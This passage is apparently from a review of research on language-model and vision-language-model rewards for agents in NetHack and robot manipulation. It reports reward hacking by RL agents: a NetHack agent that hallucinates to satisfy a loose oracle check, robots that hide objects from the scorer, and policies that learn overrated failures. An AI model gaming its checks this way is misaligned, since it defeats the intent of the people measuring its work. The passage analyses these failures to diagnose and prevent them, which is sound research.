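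Agents trained with both rewards reached the third level more often with labels from Llama 2 70B than with labels from the versions with 13 or 7 billion parameters. But when Zheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, they found no significant difference between the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the score and oracle tasks.

Changing one sentence in the prompt was enough to produce different kinds of player. Klissarov and colleagues compared three such prompts with a prompt that named no preference:

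| Preference in the prompt | Change in the matching behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collect gold, avoid combat | 106% more gold | 64% to 157% |
| Go down the dungeon, avoid combat | 17% more descents | 9% to 26% |
| Fight monsters, ignore gold | 150% more kills | 140% to 161% |

The gold prompt also raised the score of messages that suggest gold is nearby, such as "You hear someone counting money." The combat prompt did not specify whom to fight, so it also raised the score of the game's request to confirm an attack on the player's own dog.

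### The part played by variety

Because the formula gives rewards for new messages, *Motif* might have succeeded by encouraging variety rather than through the language model's judgement. Klissarov and colleagues tested this by removing the language model and giving every message a value of 1. The resulting agents were not competitive with *Motif*.

More sophisticated exploration bonuses did not help much either. The best known, random network distillation, trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network and rewards the agent for observations where the prediction is still poor, which are usually unfamiliar ones. Klissarov and colleagues tried this method and two newer ones, E3B and NovelD, and tuned the weight of each. None significantly improved on the game score alone when added to it. Random network distillation eventually beat *Motif* at reaching the second level, but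 its success rate for the third and fourth levels was zero. Some of the bonuses helped with the fourth level, but only when combined with the task reward, and none made meaningful progress towards the oracle. NetHack offers far more new situations than an agent can try, and most of them don't help it progress.

The language model's scores also failed as a reward without the push towards variety. When Klissarov and colleagues removed the division by the count, agents fell into endless loops. The model rated messages about armour and weapons highly, which was reasonable because a stronger character survives longer. But the score task does not include the commands for using such objects, so the agents kept returning to objects they could not use. Changing the threshold made little difference over a wide range of values.

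Zheng and colleagues obtained a similar result with a much cruder reward. They represented each word as a list of numbers, added up the lists for the message and for a text describing the goal, and used the cosine similarity of the two sums as the reward. When they divided this reward by the cube of the count, agents performed almost as well as with *Motif*. Without the division, agents failed on all three tasks tested.

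The learned reward would therefore probably not have worked in its plain form. The missing commands explain some of the failure in *Motif*, and nobody has shown what would happen with a complete set. But a fixed score for each message has a more general weakness in a long game, because the agent can earn it again and again. The count fixes this with a hand-written rule that contains no knowledge of NetHack. The language model's scores indicate which new events are worth pursuing.

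### How much help the agent had

The messages came from agents trained for a billion steps on the game score, so the learned reward was not independent of the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues tested how much this mattered by discarding the higher-scoring games. Performance hardly changed when they kept only messages from games below 700 points, but it collapsed when they lowered the limit to 400. The lower limit also left only a few tens of thousands of pairs, so the collapse may have been due to too little data rather than weak players. The agents in this test also received the game score during training. The experiment suggests that the messages need not come from strong players, but it cannot show that beginners' messages would be enough.

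The default prompt's hint about monsters, gold and stairs also helped. Without it, agents trained only on the learned reward did significantly worse on the score task, though they still performed well. Llama 2 had evidently learned a lot about the game during training. When asked, it accurately described the amulet, the monsters and the permanence of death, whereas an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described NetHack as a first-person shooter. A language model would not have such knowledge of a game that nobody had written about.

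The game's own messages may help the most. People who know what matters to a player wrote these messages, which describe events such as a kill, a new experience level or a hidden passage in plain English. The language model only has to decide whether the event is good. A robot arm produces no such messages, so a model rating its behavior must first work out from the picture what happened.

### Learning the reward during play

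Zheng and colleagues removed the message collection step. Their system, ONI (for online intrinsic rewards), starts with an untrained agent and no labels. The agent plays 480 games in parallel, at up to about 30,000 steps per second, while a language model on a separate machine labels new messages. These labels update the reward as the agent plays. The model labels the newest messages first, so the labels cover the part of the game the agent has just reached.

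The language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, cannot keep up with this pace. In a run of two billion steps, which took 19 to 20 hours, it labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the observations. That goes further than it sounds, because most steps produce no message and the system can reuse a label each time the same message returns. Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning the labels into a reward:

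- Retrieval stores each message with a label of 1 for helpful or 0 for unhelpful, and looks it up when it appears again. A message without a label earns nothing.
- Classification trains a network to predict the label, and pays 1 if the predicted probability of "helpful" is above one half. It can therefore reward messages that the language model has never seen.
- Ranking has the language model compare pairs of messages and fits a score to its choices, as in *Motif*.

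All three methods divide the reward by the cube of the count. Retrieval and classification give the same reward for a few gold pieces as for several hundred. Ranking can reward them differently, but it did not perform significantly better than classification, perhaps because the agents saw only the early game and its limited range of messages. Retrieval performed nearly as well as classification, but when Zheng and colleagues kept only one label in a hundred, retrieval's performance dropped sharply while classification's stayed about the same.

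When Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates from the pool of messages that the language model compared, the agents trained with ranking failed to learn. The researchers suspect that common messages, above all the blank one, then appeared in too few comparisons for the network to score them reliably. Because the blank message is so common, an error in its score affects a large part of the game.

The runs without any task reward are the most relevant to whether agents can learn from a language model's scores alone. In these runs, all three versions of ONI made progress in experience, depth, gold and places visited. The classification version did better than *Motif* on three of these four measures, without using messages collected from agents trained on the game's score. An agent can thus learn useful behaviour in NetHack from a reward based only on its own play and a language model's labels.

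The prompt, however, gave more help than the one in *Motif*. For retrieval and classification, it repeated the sentence about monsters, gold and stairs, and added four worked examples. One labelled a kill that led to a new experience level as helpful, and two others labelled signs of gold as helpful. The prompt therefore came close to naming three of the four measures of progress. It did not mention visiting many places, so progress on that measure is better evidence of behaviour nobody asked for, although the count also encourages an agent to move on.

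The crude reward based on word similarity also did well in these runs. But when Zheng and colleagues gave it two opposite goals, to collect gold without killing monsters and to kill monsters without collecting gold, the resulting agents behaved almost identically. The two texts contain much the same words. With ONI, one agent concentrated on gold and the other on combat. A rough idea of relevance combined with variety may be enough for general progress in the early game, but following a specific instruction requires a model that can interpret a sentence.

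### The oracle that was not there

Klissarov and colleagues trained the agent that hallucinated the oracle on the learned reward and the task reward together. Its success rate of about 30% looked like a breakthrough, because no earlier method had made real progress on this task without demonstrations by people. (Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results in machine learning, put the rate at 40%.)

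The trick took considerable skill. The agent had to survive for thousands of turns until it found a yellow mold, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations, then kill it and eat it. To a hallucinating player, every monster looks like a randomly chosen creature that keeps changing. The agent therefore had to find another monster and, contrary to its usual habit, not attack it while waiting for it to look like the oracle. This worked because the program checks only whether the oracle's symbol is next to the player's on the screen.

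Pierluca D'Oro, one of *Motif*'s two lead authors, described the case in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*. A reader of that account doubted that this could work so often. With about 385 kinds of monster, the agent would have to spend about 137 turns beside a hostile monster to have a 30% chance of seeing the oracle. One of the lead authors looked into the agent's behaviour again and found that pressing the Enter key changes the hallucination without using up a turn. The agent could therefore stand next to the monster and press Enter until the oracle appeared, without giving the monster a chance to strike.

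The agent found this trick by trial and error. The language model had only compared messages and did not suggest it. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick because they lacked the skill to survive long enough, and those trained on the learned reward alone had no reason to look for the oracle's symbol. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards can each lead to acceptable behaviour alone but to unwanted behaviour when added together. The loophole was in the human-written task reward, and the learned reward made the agent capable enough to exploit it.

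A small change to the prompt changed the outcome. The new version asked the language model for the same judgement in slightly different words, called the texts "messages" instead of "descriptions", and told it to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained with the resulting labels went down through the dungeon and looked for the real oracle. On the score task, the two prompts gave similar results. Many styles of play can earn points, so small differences between rewards matter less there than in a task with one narrow condition for success. No one could have predicted from the wording of the two prompts which one would lead to the trick.

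Klissarov and colleagues also closed the loophole by counting success only when the agent was not hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still found the oracle, though less often. Agents trained on the learned reward alone did only slightly better than the baselines, which had made almost no progress. Playing well in general rarely leads an agent to the one place in the dungeon where the oracle lives.

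### Reaching specific goals

Later work confirmed that agents trained on a single learned reward have trouble reaching distant goals. In *MaestroMotif*, Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues (2024) trained agents to reach three places in NetHack: the Gnomish Mines (a side branch of the dungeon with a hidden entrance), Minetown (a settlement inside the Mines) and Delphi (the oracle's level). For each place, they trained one set of agents with a *Motif* reward based on a description of the goal, and another on the task reward plus the game score.

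The MaestroMotif method divides the game into five skills: exploring, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. Each skill has its own reward, based on a language model's preferences. A second language model writes a program that switches between the skills to reach a given goal, with no further training.

| Destination | MaestroMotif | One *Motif* reward | Task reward plus score |
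|---|---|---|---|
| Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Delphi | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Minetown | 7.2% | 0% | 0% |

The difference was even clearer for tasks with several stages, such as finding the Mines, eating there when hungry, and then going to Delphi. MaestroMotif completed three such tasks in 7% to 25% of attempts, while agents with a single *Motif* reward never completed any.

The agent learned the five skills only from the language model's feedback, without a task reward, so in this sense the result supports training on learned rewards alone. But people chose the skills, described when each should start and stop, and outlined how the agent should alternate between them during training. This alternation proved essential, since most skills failed to achieve high reward, even on their own reward functions, when Klissarov and colleagues trained each in separate games. An agent learning to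 trade first has to find a shop, and it seldom gets that far until it can explore and use the stairs.

The language model also needed more information than before, because game messages alone were not enough to tell the skills apart. Klissarov and colleagues added the dungeon level and experience level, and showed the model how the situation had changed over the previous 100 steps. They also tested agents that earned high game scores, including some that had learned by imitating experts. These agents rarely reached any of the destinations or traded much, so *Motif*'s win on the score task is weaker evidence of skilled play than it seems.

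More recent research uses language models in other roles. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a language model set goals to guide an agent's exploration in Crafter, a game of gathering materials and making tools. Crafter has 22 achievements, some of which depend on a long series of others, so it measures progress in more detail than a single score would. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), the NetHack player is itself a language model, trained on changes in the game score. However, the paper measures success mainly by a scale of progress derived from human games.

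## Can a robot learn a task with a vision-language model as its only reward?

Robots that started with random movements have learned short tasks from a vision-language model's scores alone. The model scored them from camera images, without messages like NetHack's. In a test of 40 tasks, robots learned 24 with a model trained specifically to score robots, but no more than seven with any general-purpose model.

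### Early attempts in simulation

In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid whose only reward was the CLIP similarity between an image of it and a sentence describing a pose. It mastered five poses and put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time. The figures come from the best of four training runs, chosen by CLIP's score. The humanoid did not learn to cross its arms, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing because the two look so similar. It also did not learn to stand on one leg, which may have been physically impossible because its feet are round.

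The method depended heavily on the size of the model. Agents learned to kneel only with the largest CLIP model then available to the public, and the three smaller ones produced a success rate of 0%, although the agreement between CLIP's scores and human labels improved smoothly with size. A moderate improvement in the scores can therefore turn complete failure into complete success, and it is hard to predict when this will happen. Success also depended on how the simulation looked. The humanoid knelt in 36% of attempts with the original graphics, 91% with realistic textures, and 100% when the camera angle was also improved.

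In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) replaced similarity with an early form of the image comparisons described above. They had Gemini Pro or GPT-4V describe two pictures from the agent's recent experience and choose the one closer to the goal, and they trained a small network on the choices. They tested the method on seven simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to folding a cloth, with five runs each. CLIP similarity solved only the pole task. The model's comparisons did better on every task, and on six of the seven they worked at least as well as comparisons made with the simulator's reward function. They worked better for sweeping a cube into a hole, possibly because the simulator's reward function also rewards grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

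These agents had some help from the simulator. For the three tasks with a robot arm, Wang and colleagues made the arm invisible in the pictures so that the vision-language model would focus on the drawer or the ball. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real robot someone would have to edit the arm out of every picture. The policy also received the simulator's internal variables instead of pictures, so only the reward depended on vision. The learned reward rose unevenly, with many small dips even during a perfect demonstration.

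### How SOLE-R1 scores a robot

Schroeder and colleagues built SOLE-R1 to meet the strict definition of "alone", in which the policy starts out random and gets no task reward or demonstrations, and nobody adjusts the scoring model to the task.

At each step, SOLE-R1 receives the instruction, the first picture of the episode, the most recent pictures and its own previous estimate of progress. It generates a short text about what has changed, whether the change helps and what remains to be done. In a drawer task, for example, it might generate a statement that the gripper has moved closer to the handle but the drawer hasn't moved. It then outputs a whole number from −100 to 100, where 0 is the starting state and 100 is a completed task. Because a wrong estimate could carry over to later steps, Schroeder and colleagues left the previous estimate out of about 30% of the training examples.

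A simple rule turns the progress estimate p_t into a reward:

$$r_t=\psi\cdot\mathrm{clip}(p_t,-c,c)$$

The clip function limits values to ±c, and ψ sets the scale. For illustration, if c = 100 and ψ = 0.01, an estimate of 40 gives a reward of 0.4. The agent receives this reward for every step it spends at 40, whether or not it is still improving. Schroeder and colleagues also tried potential-based shaping, which rewards the change in the score, but found the simpler rule sufficient. The fixed episode length probably helps. On the real robot, an arm that opens the drawer after eight steps keeps collecting a high reward for the remaining twelve, so it has no reason to delay, unlike the agent in *SENSEI* that hovered beside the chest.

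### Training the scorer on imperfect attempts

An agent that starts with random actions mostly fails, but robot video datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations. Schroeder and colleagues therefore generated their own videos of imperfect attempts. In simulation, they interrupted expert demonstrations with several random actions that moved the arm off course. Each video then either ended or showed the arm returning to a later point in the demonstration. Because the interruptions occurred throughout the task, some videos show the arm grasping an object and then dropping it. For drawers and doors, they used equal numbers of videos from each of five stages, from a failed approach to a fully opened or closed drawer.

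The researchers couldn't replay a real robot's video with different actions, so they played parts of it backwards. A drawer that was opening then appears to close, so the correct progress value falls.

In simulation, the progress values came from the distance formula in the first section. For real videos, they came from time: frame t of a demonstration with T frames has a progress of (t − 1)/(T − 1), so the sixth of eleven frames counts as 50%. Other models wrote the explanations for simulated videos by rewording templates filled in with the measured distances. For real videos, a vision-language model wrote the explanations. It was given the correct progress value first, which kept it from describing a success that had not occurred.

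This produced 1.2 million explained steps from about 41,000 videos. Schroeder and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, on these steps mixed with general exercises in spatial reasoning and spotting differences between pictures. In this first stage, the model learned to reproduce whole answers. The progress number makes up only a few characters of each answer, so its accuracy had little influence on training.

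A second stage corrected this with reinforcement learning, applied to the scoring model itself. The model generated eight answers to each question, and a program rewarded each answer by the formula

$$r_{\text{acc}}=\alpha\,e^{-|\hat p-p|/\tau}$$

where p̂ is the model's estimate, p is the correct value, and α and τ set the size of the reward and how fast it shrinks with the error. An accurate number earned up to 1.5 points and a correctly formatted answer up to 0.5. Robots trained with the resulting model succeeded more consistently than robots trained with the version from the first stage.

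### Results on 40 tasks

With SOLE-R1 as the only reward, agents reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with seven tasks with GPT-5 and five with the best Gemini model. Schroeder and colleagues also tested seven specialised models that produce a score without written reasoning. Agents trained with these had almost no success, except on four tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, where some agents exceeded 40%.

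Many of the 40 tasks resembled those in SOLE-R1's training videos, which included drawers, doors and microwaves, but others, such as sliding a puck into a net or closing a window, did not. SOLE-R1 also worked for types of robot that were not in its training, including the Sawyer arm in Meta-World. When Schroeder and colleagues trained versions of the model on fewer types of task, agents could learn fewer new tasks.

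The simulation results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds (starting values for the random number generator). Each of the six real-robot tasks had only one training run, followed by ten test attempts. A policy that succeeds half the time would get three to seven successes in ten attempts about 89% of the time, so a result near 50% doesn't establish whether the policy's true success rate is above or below half. A second training run might also have given different results.

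The researchers also made the real tasks easier to explore. They confined the hand to a space so small (10 by 20 by 5 centimetres for the drawer) that a single action could move it from one side to the other. The gripper kept a fixed orientation, and a person restored the scene between episodes. These measures greatly increase the chance that a random movement touches the handle, although they don't give the agent a reward. The real-robot runs suggest that a robot can learn without a person judging its attempts, but they don't show that it could find the handle in an open room.

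GPT-5 and Gemini were tested under somewhat different conditions from SOLE-R1. On the real robot, they scored only ten of the twenty pictures in each episode because they needed eight to nine seconds per picture, while SOLE-R1 needed one second. They received only the outside view because they did worse when the wrist camera was included and sometimes described several robots when there was only one.

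### Perceived and true success

Schroeder and colleagues examined why agents failed on the 16 tasks where SOLE-R1 fell short. For each task, they measured perceived success by averaging the highest progress estimate from each episode. They calculated true success in the same way from the hidden task reward.

Agents trained with GPT-5 and the Gemini models mostly failed by reward hacking, where perceived success was high but true success was low. Under SOLE-R1, perceived and true success were usually both low, a failure that Schroeder and colleagues call signal-limited. The comparison excludes the specialised RoboReward model because it gives only one score per episode.

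Perceived success uses the highest estimate in an episode, so one picture with a badly overestimated score is enough to raise it. This makes perceived success a suitable warning sign, because the agent can exploit a single such picture if it can learn to reproduce it.

Schroeder and colleagues also went through 100 recorded attempts by hand and assigned each failure to a main type of error:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
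|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not determine an object's state | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Mistook a promising pose for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was trained on robot data, but this did little to stop it from reporting false successes. A typical error was to mistake an object hidden behind the gripper for one the gripper had lifted. An agent can learn to hide an object more easily than to lift it.

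SOLE-R1 tended to give low scores in uncertain cases, such as when a part might not have been fully inserted. This protects against false positives, but it can withhold reward from an attempt that nearly worked. The two most common errors, which account for 63% of its reviewed failures, both involve evidence that the model failed to detect or interpret, so much of the weak signal came from wrong scores. The review had no separate category for agents that received accurate low scores and never found a better behavior, so it doesn't show how often that happened.

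On many of the failed tasks, SOLE-R1's estimates also correlated only weakly with actual progress, so the agent could not have followed them to the goal. On these tasks, agents hovered near an object, tapped a handle repeatedly, or opened and closed the gripper without moving anything.

Schroeder and colleagues retrained the model without some parts of its training to see which failures each part prevented. Without the written explanations, the scores became flatter and responded late to small but important events, such as the gripper closing, so more agents failed for lack of a usable signal. When the researchers removed the videos with random actions and kept the reversed ones, reward hacking increased substantially. Reversed videos show competent work being undone, so the model had never seen an arm fumbling beside a handle. Reward hacking also increased when they removed the general exercises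 in spatial reasoning, because hiding an object or changing its appearance could then fool the model more easily.

### Getting by with an unreliable judge

*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) is designed to tolerate the scoring model's mistakes rather than to improve the model. It uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, and trains agents from scratch in simulation, with no task reward and no demonstrations.

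The system keeps up to ten pictures of promising situations that the agent has reached. At regular intervals, Gemini compares pictures from the agent's latest episode with the best one so far, and any picture it prefers joins the collection. Gemini also compares pairs within the collection, and the results determine a rating for each picture, as in the Elo system for chess players. Let e_i and e_j be the ratings of two pictures, and let C determine how much a difference between them matters. The expected result for picture i is then

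$$E_i=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(e_i-e_j)/C}}$$

After each comparison, the rating changes in proportion to the gap between the actual result S_i and the expected one:

$$e_i\leftarrow e_i+T\,(S_i-E_i)$$

The constant T limits how far one comparison can move a rating. With typical chess settings (C = 400, T = 32, and a result of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss), a picture that leads by 200 points has an expected result of 0.76. If Gemini wrongly picks the other picture, the lead shrinks to about 150 points, and later comparisons can restore it.

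Every 5,000 steps, the picture with the highest rating becomes the agent's target. A small network compresses each picture into 16 numbers, and the reward is the negative distance between the numbers for the current picture and those for the target:

$$R_t=-\lVert z_t-z^{*}\rVert$$

The agent can therefore receive a reward at every step without querying Gemini again. Once it has opened the drawer slightly, random variations in its behaviour may open the drawer a little further, and an image of that new position can become the next target.

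Zakharov and Whiteson report that *GoalLadder* had an average success rate of about 95% over seven tasks, compared with about 45% for the method of Wang and colleagues. Two of the tasks were classic control problems and five came from Meta-World, with three runs each. Both methods used the same version of Gemini and the same number of queries. That was probably too few queries for Wang and colleagues' method, which has to train a whole reward function from the answers, and this time the robot arm was visible in the pictures. *GoalLadder* nearly matched agents trained on the simulator's own reward. It did clearly better than them at opening a drawer, because they sometimes learned to reach the drawer but not to pull it.

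Given these results, a general-purpose model probably does not have to be a precise judge to train a robot. Gemini 2.0 Flash is older than the general models that Schroeder and colleagues tested, but it only had to choose between pictures, and many choices contributed to each target. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had to estimate progress at every step, and every mistake directly affected the reward. However, the tasks differ too, and nobody has compared the two methods on the same 40 tasks.

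*GoalLadder* needs a goal that a single picture can show, so it could not teach a robot to keep stirring a pot. Its reward assumes that pictures with similar contents show similar progress, which may be false when an important detail takes up little of the picture, such as a latch that determines whether a door can open. The method also needs a visible improvement within reach of the current target, so the target does not change if the next useful step requires a long series of actions with no visible effect.

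### Starting from a policy that sometimes succeeds

Most specialised scoring models have proved useful in an easier setting, where the robot's policy already produces roughly the right behaviour. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a real robot arm on two tasks, opening a drawer and placing a toy monkey on a towel. The policy had already been trained on a large collection of demonstrations of other tasks. It produces each action by gradually turning random noise into a movement. The reinforcement learning algorithm leaves this process unchanged and learns only which noise to start from, so the robot explores among movements that already look competent.

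The starting policy opened the drawer in 10% of attempts and placed the monkey in 5%. Lee and colleagues recorded 20 attempts before training began, and at a 10% success rate, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 88%. The difficulty of finding a first success can prevent a randomly moving arm from learning, but the starting policy had mostly removed it before the scoring model gave its first score.

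The scoring model rates a whole episode from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues compared it with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and with a person who gave a reward for each success:

| Source of the reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Because the starting policy and learning algorithm were the same in each case, the gap between the person and the models comes mainly from the rewards. Each success rate comes from 20 test attempts, so the ten-point difference on the drawer is a difference of two attempts.

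Gemini made some large scoring errors, such as giving 5 out of 5 to an episode in which the drawer stayed shut and 2 out of 5 to one in which the robot opened it. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the video of the closed drawer, it produced a description in which the gripper grasped the handle and pulled the box. It had recognised the objects correctly but filled in the events that would normally follow.

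*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also started from a pretrained policy, the general-purpose robot policy π0. Its scoring model estimates progress for every image and detects when the task is finished, so a person only had to put the objects back. In at most 45 minutes of training, success on one task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when the rewards came from RoboReward. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

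The table summarises what the policies had to begin with. None of the training runs in it used a task reward.

| Work | Starting policy | Demonstrations for the policy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroeder and colleagues | Random | None | At least 50% on 24 of 40 tasks |
| Zakharov and Whiteson | Random | None | About 95% on average over seven simulated tasks |
| Lee and colleagues | Pretrained | Yes, of other tasks | From 5% to 50% and from 10% to 80% |
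| Liang and colleagues | Pretrained | Yes, in earlier training | From 20% to 85% and from 20% to 70% |

*Large Reward Models* belongs with the pretrained group, since its policy had already learned by imitation. *TOPReward* (2026) differs mainly in how it obtains the score. It gives a vision-language model the video so far, along with a statement that the robot completes the task, and computes the probability that the model's next word would be "True". The reward is the logarithm of this probability:

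$$r_t=\log p(\text{True}\mid\text{video up to step }t,\ \text{prompt})$$

A probability of 0.5 gives a reward of about −0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about −4.6. This method needs no extra training, and the model doesn't have to express its judgement as a number.

Schroeder and colleagues tested all four of these scoring models, among other specialised models, with a random starting policy and no task reward or demonstrations. *TOPReward* and *Large Reward Models* led to almost no success on any task, and RoboReward and Robometer led to almost none outside Meta-World. Schroeder and colleagues blame the lack of written reasoning and a reliance on expert videos. The second explanation doesn't fit Robometer, whose million training videos include many failures. For RoboReward, a simpler explanation is that it gives only one score, at the end of an episode. A random arm that never gets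 near the drawer receives the same low score every time, so it has nothing to learn from.

Robometer has also helped agents learn from scratch. Liang and colleagues trained agents on two simulated tasks, with five runs each, and the agents learned two to four times faster with Robometer than with a sparse task reward. But the researchers chose tasks on which agents eventually reached nearly 100% success with the sparse reward, so random exploration was already enough to find the goal and the learned reward saved time.

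Starting with a pretrained policy doesn't guarantee success on a hard task either. When Schroeder and colleagues used SOLE-R1 to steer such a policy through a long task in a cluttered scene, its success rate rose from 2% to a median of 12%. A sparse reward didn't improve the success rate.

Three of these groups found that a scoring model needs examples of failure in its training data. Lee and colleagues created failures by cutting videos short and by changing the instructions paired with successful videos, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became an example of failing to put it on a shelf. Without these examples, the average error of their smaller model rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. Liang and colleagues measured how well their model ranked failed, partial and successful attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1. It scored 0.31 when trained only on progress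 in successful videos, 0.54 when also trained to compare videos, and 0.64 when the comparisons included real failures. Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with random actions also suggests that training needs to include failures, and it links their absence to reward hacking.

### Newer general-purpose models

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on 2,831 robot videos with human-checked ratings, measuring the average difference between each model's rating and the correct one. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, at 0.67 points, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69. The larger GPT-5 had an error of 0.81, Gemini 3 Pro 0.85 and GPT-5.2 0.89, so newer or larger general-purpose models were not consistently better. Results also varied widely between robots and camera angles. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of any model on one set of videos, at 0.40, but an error of 1.49 on another.

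Lower error on recorded videos predicts better training to some extent. In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a scoring model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on its scores. But average error counts mistakes of the same size equally, whether they occur in a rare accident or in a pose that a robot can easily repeat. GPT-5 had one of the lowest errors in the ranking, yet agents in Schroeder and colleagues' experiments still learned to exploit it, which recorded robots can't do because their behaviour doesn't change in response to the scores.

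The general-purpose models in these comparisons all date from 2025, so the results may underestimate what current models can do as the only reward.

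## What do wrong scores do to the agent?

Wrong scores do the most harm to an agent that rarely succeeds. Suppose a robot arm is learning to open a drawer, and a reward model gives it a reward whenever the model detects a success. The model detects 90% of real successes but also rewards 2% of failures. Early in training, the arm opens the drawer in one episode out of 1,000. Over 100,000 episodes, it gets 90 correct rewards for its 100 successes and 1,998 wrong ones for its 99,900 failures, so only about 4% of its rewards are correct. If the arm succeeded half the time, the same model would give 45,000 correct rewards and 1,000 wrong ones, so about 98% would be correct.

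For an agent with success rate p, the deserved share is

$$\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p+0.02\,(1-p)}$$

This share passes one half when p reaches about 2.2%. Below that point, a model that detected every success would hardly help. It would raise the beginner's share only from 4.3% to 4.8%, whereas cutting the false positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 31%.

The calculation assumes that the error rate stays the same, but training tends to raise it. Suppose the 2% of failures that earn a reward are the ones where the gripper hides the drawer from the camera. The agent learns to repeat whatever earned a reward, so it hides the drawer more often. If it comes to do so in half of its failures, the model wrongly rewards 50% of failures, even though the model has not changed.

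Liang and colleagues counted deserved and undeserved rewards while a real robot learned a task with a bowl. RoboReward gave 6 deserved rewards and 45 undeserved ones, while Robometer gave 18 deserved rewards and no undeserved ones. The success rate of the policy trained with RoboReward still rose from 20% to 55%, so an agent can learn something even when most of its rewards are undeserved. But a policy that rarely succeeded before training would have had far fewer deserved rewards to learn from.

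### When success and failure rise together

Robometer made serious errors in a different scene. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of several. The arm started with a trained policy, which opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and pulled the upper drawer further open instead in another 14.1%. Training with Robometer's scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of these wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training with the simulator's own measure of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. RoboReward produced much the same pattern as Robometer.

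The policies behaved similarly on a real arm, without further training. In 120 attempts each, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time, the policies trained on task completion 10.0%, and those trained with Robometer 24.2%. The success rate alone would have shown an improvement in both cases.

Robometer's accuracy also looked good before training. Given a random success and a random failure by the starting policy, Robometer scores the success higher about 85% of the time. But if the failure involves the wrong drawer, this falls to 54%, little better than chance. The problem doesn't show in the overall figure because most failures are clumsy attempts that achieve nothing, which are easy to recognise.

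To explain which failures become more common, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training with a penalty for departing from the starting policy. The best policy under such a penalty gives each possible attempt τ a probability of

$$\pi(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting policy, r is the learned reward and β is the strength of the penalty. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average score is higher than the average over the attempts it can replace. In the drawer task, successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. For illustration, suppose each attempt scores exactly the average for its kind, and β is 0.5. The formula then raises successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, both at the expense of the clumsy attempts. The model doesn't have to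 prefer the wrong drawer to the right one for this to happen.

This suggests a test to run before training. The starting policy makes a few hundred attempts, a person or simulator labels them, and the experimenter checks whether any kind of failure scores above the average of the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues used this test in nine experiments and correctly predicted each time whether wrong-object failures would increase more than under the true reward. They made seven of these predictions before training. In one experiment, the arm had to stack a red cube and sometimes picked up a similar one instead. The test flagged one of three arrangements of the cubes, and the share of wrong stacks in that arrangement rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, wrong stacks disappeared.

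All these policies could already handle objects before training. An arm that started out moving at random would seldom open any drawer, so it would make different mistakes. But its average score would be very low, so almost any failure that the model overrated would score above that average.

### What similarity scores overlook

Luo and colleagues studied models built to score robots. Huang and colleagues found two faults in a method that takes less compute, measuring the cosine similarity between what an agent does and an instruction.

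Similarity scores can fail to distinguish instructions with similar wording. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" differ by one word, so their embeddings may be close together, even though obeying them has very different results. Huang and colleagues call this problem "state entanglement."

Similarity also depends too little on whether the agent has completed every part of an instruction, and in what order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn a high score just for picking up the tool, and one told to switch off a machine before repairing it may score well for repairing it and then switching it off. Huang and colleagues call this composition insensitivity.

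To test for these faults, they took recordings that matched their instructions and altered one or the other. They played recordings backwards, inserted "do not" into instructions, joined two recordings and their instructions in opposite orders, or cut off half of a joined recording. The recordings no longer fulfilled the instructions, so the scores should have dropped to the level of unrelated pairs. They stayed high, even though the model had been trained on similar altered pairs labelled as mismatches.

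### Worse than no score at all

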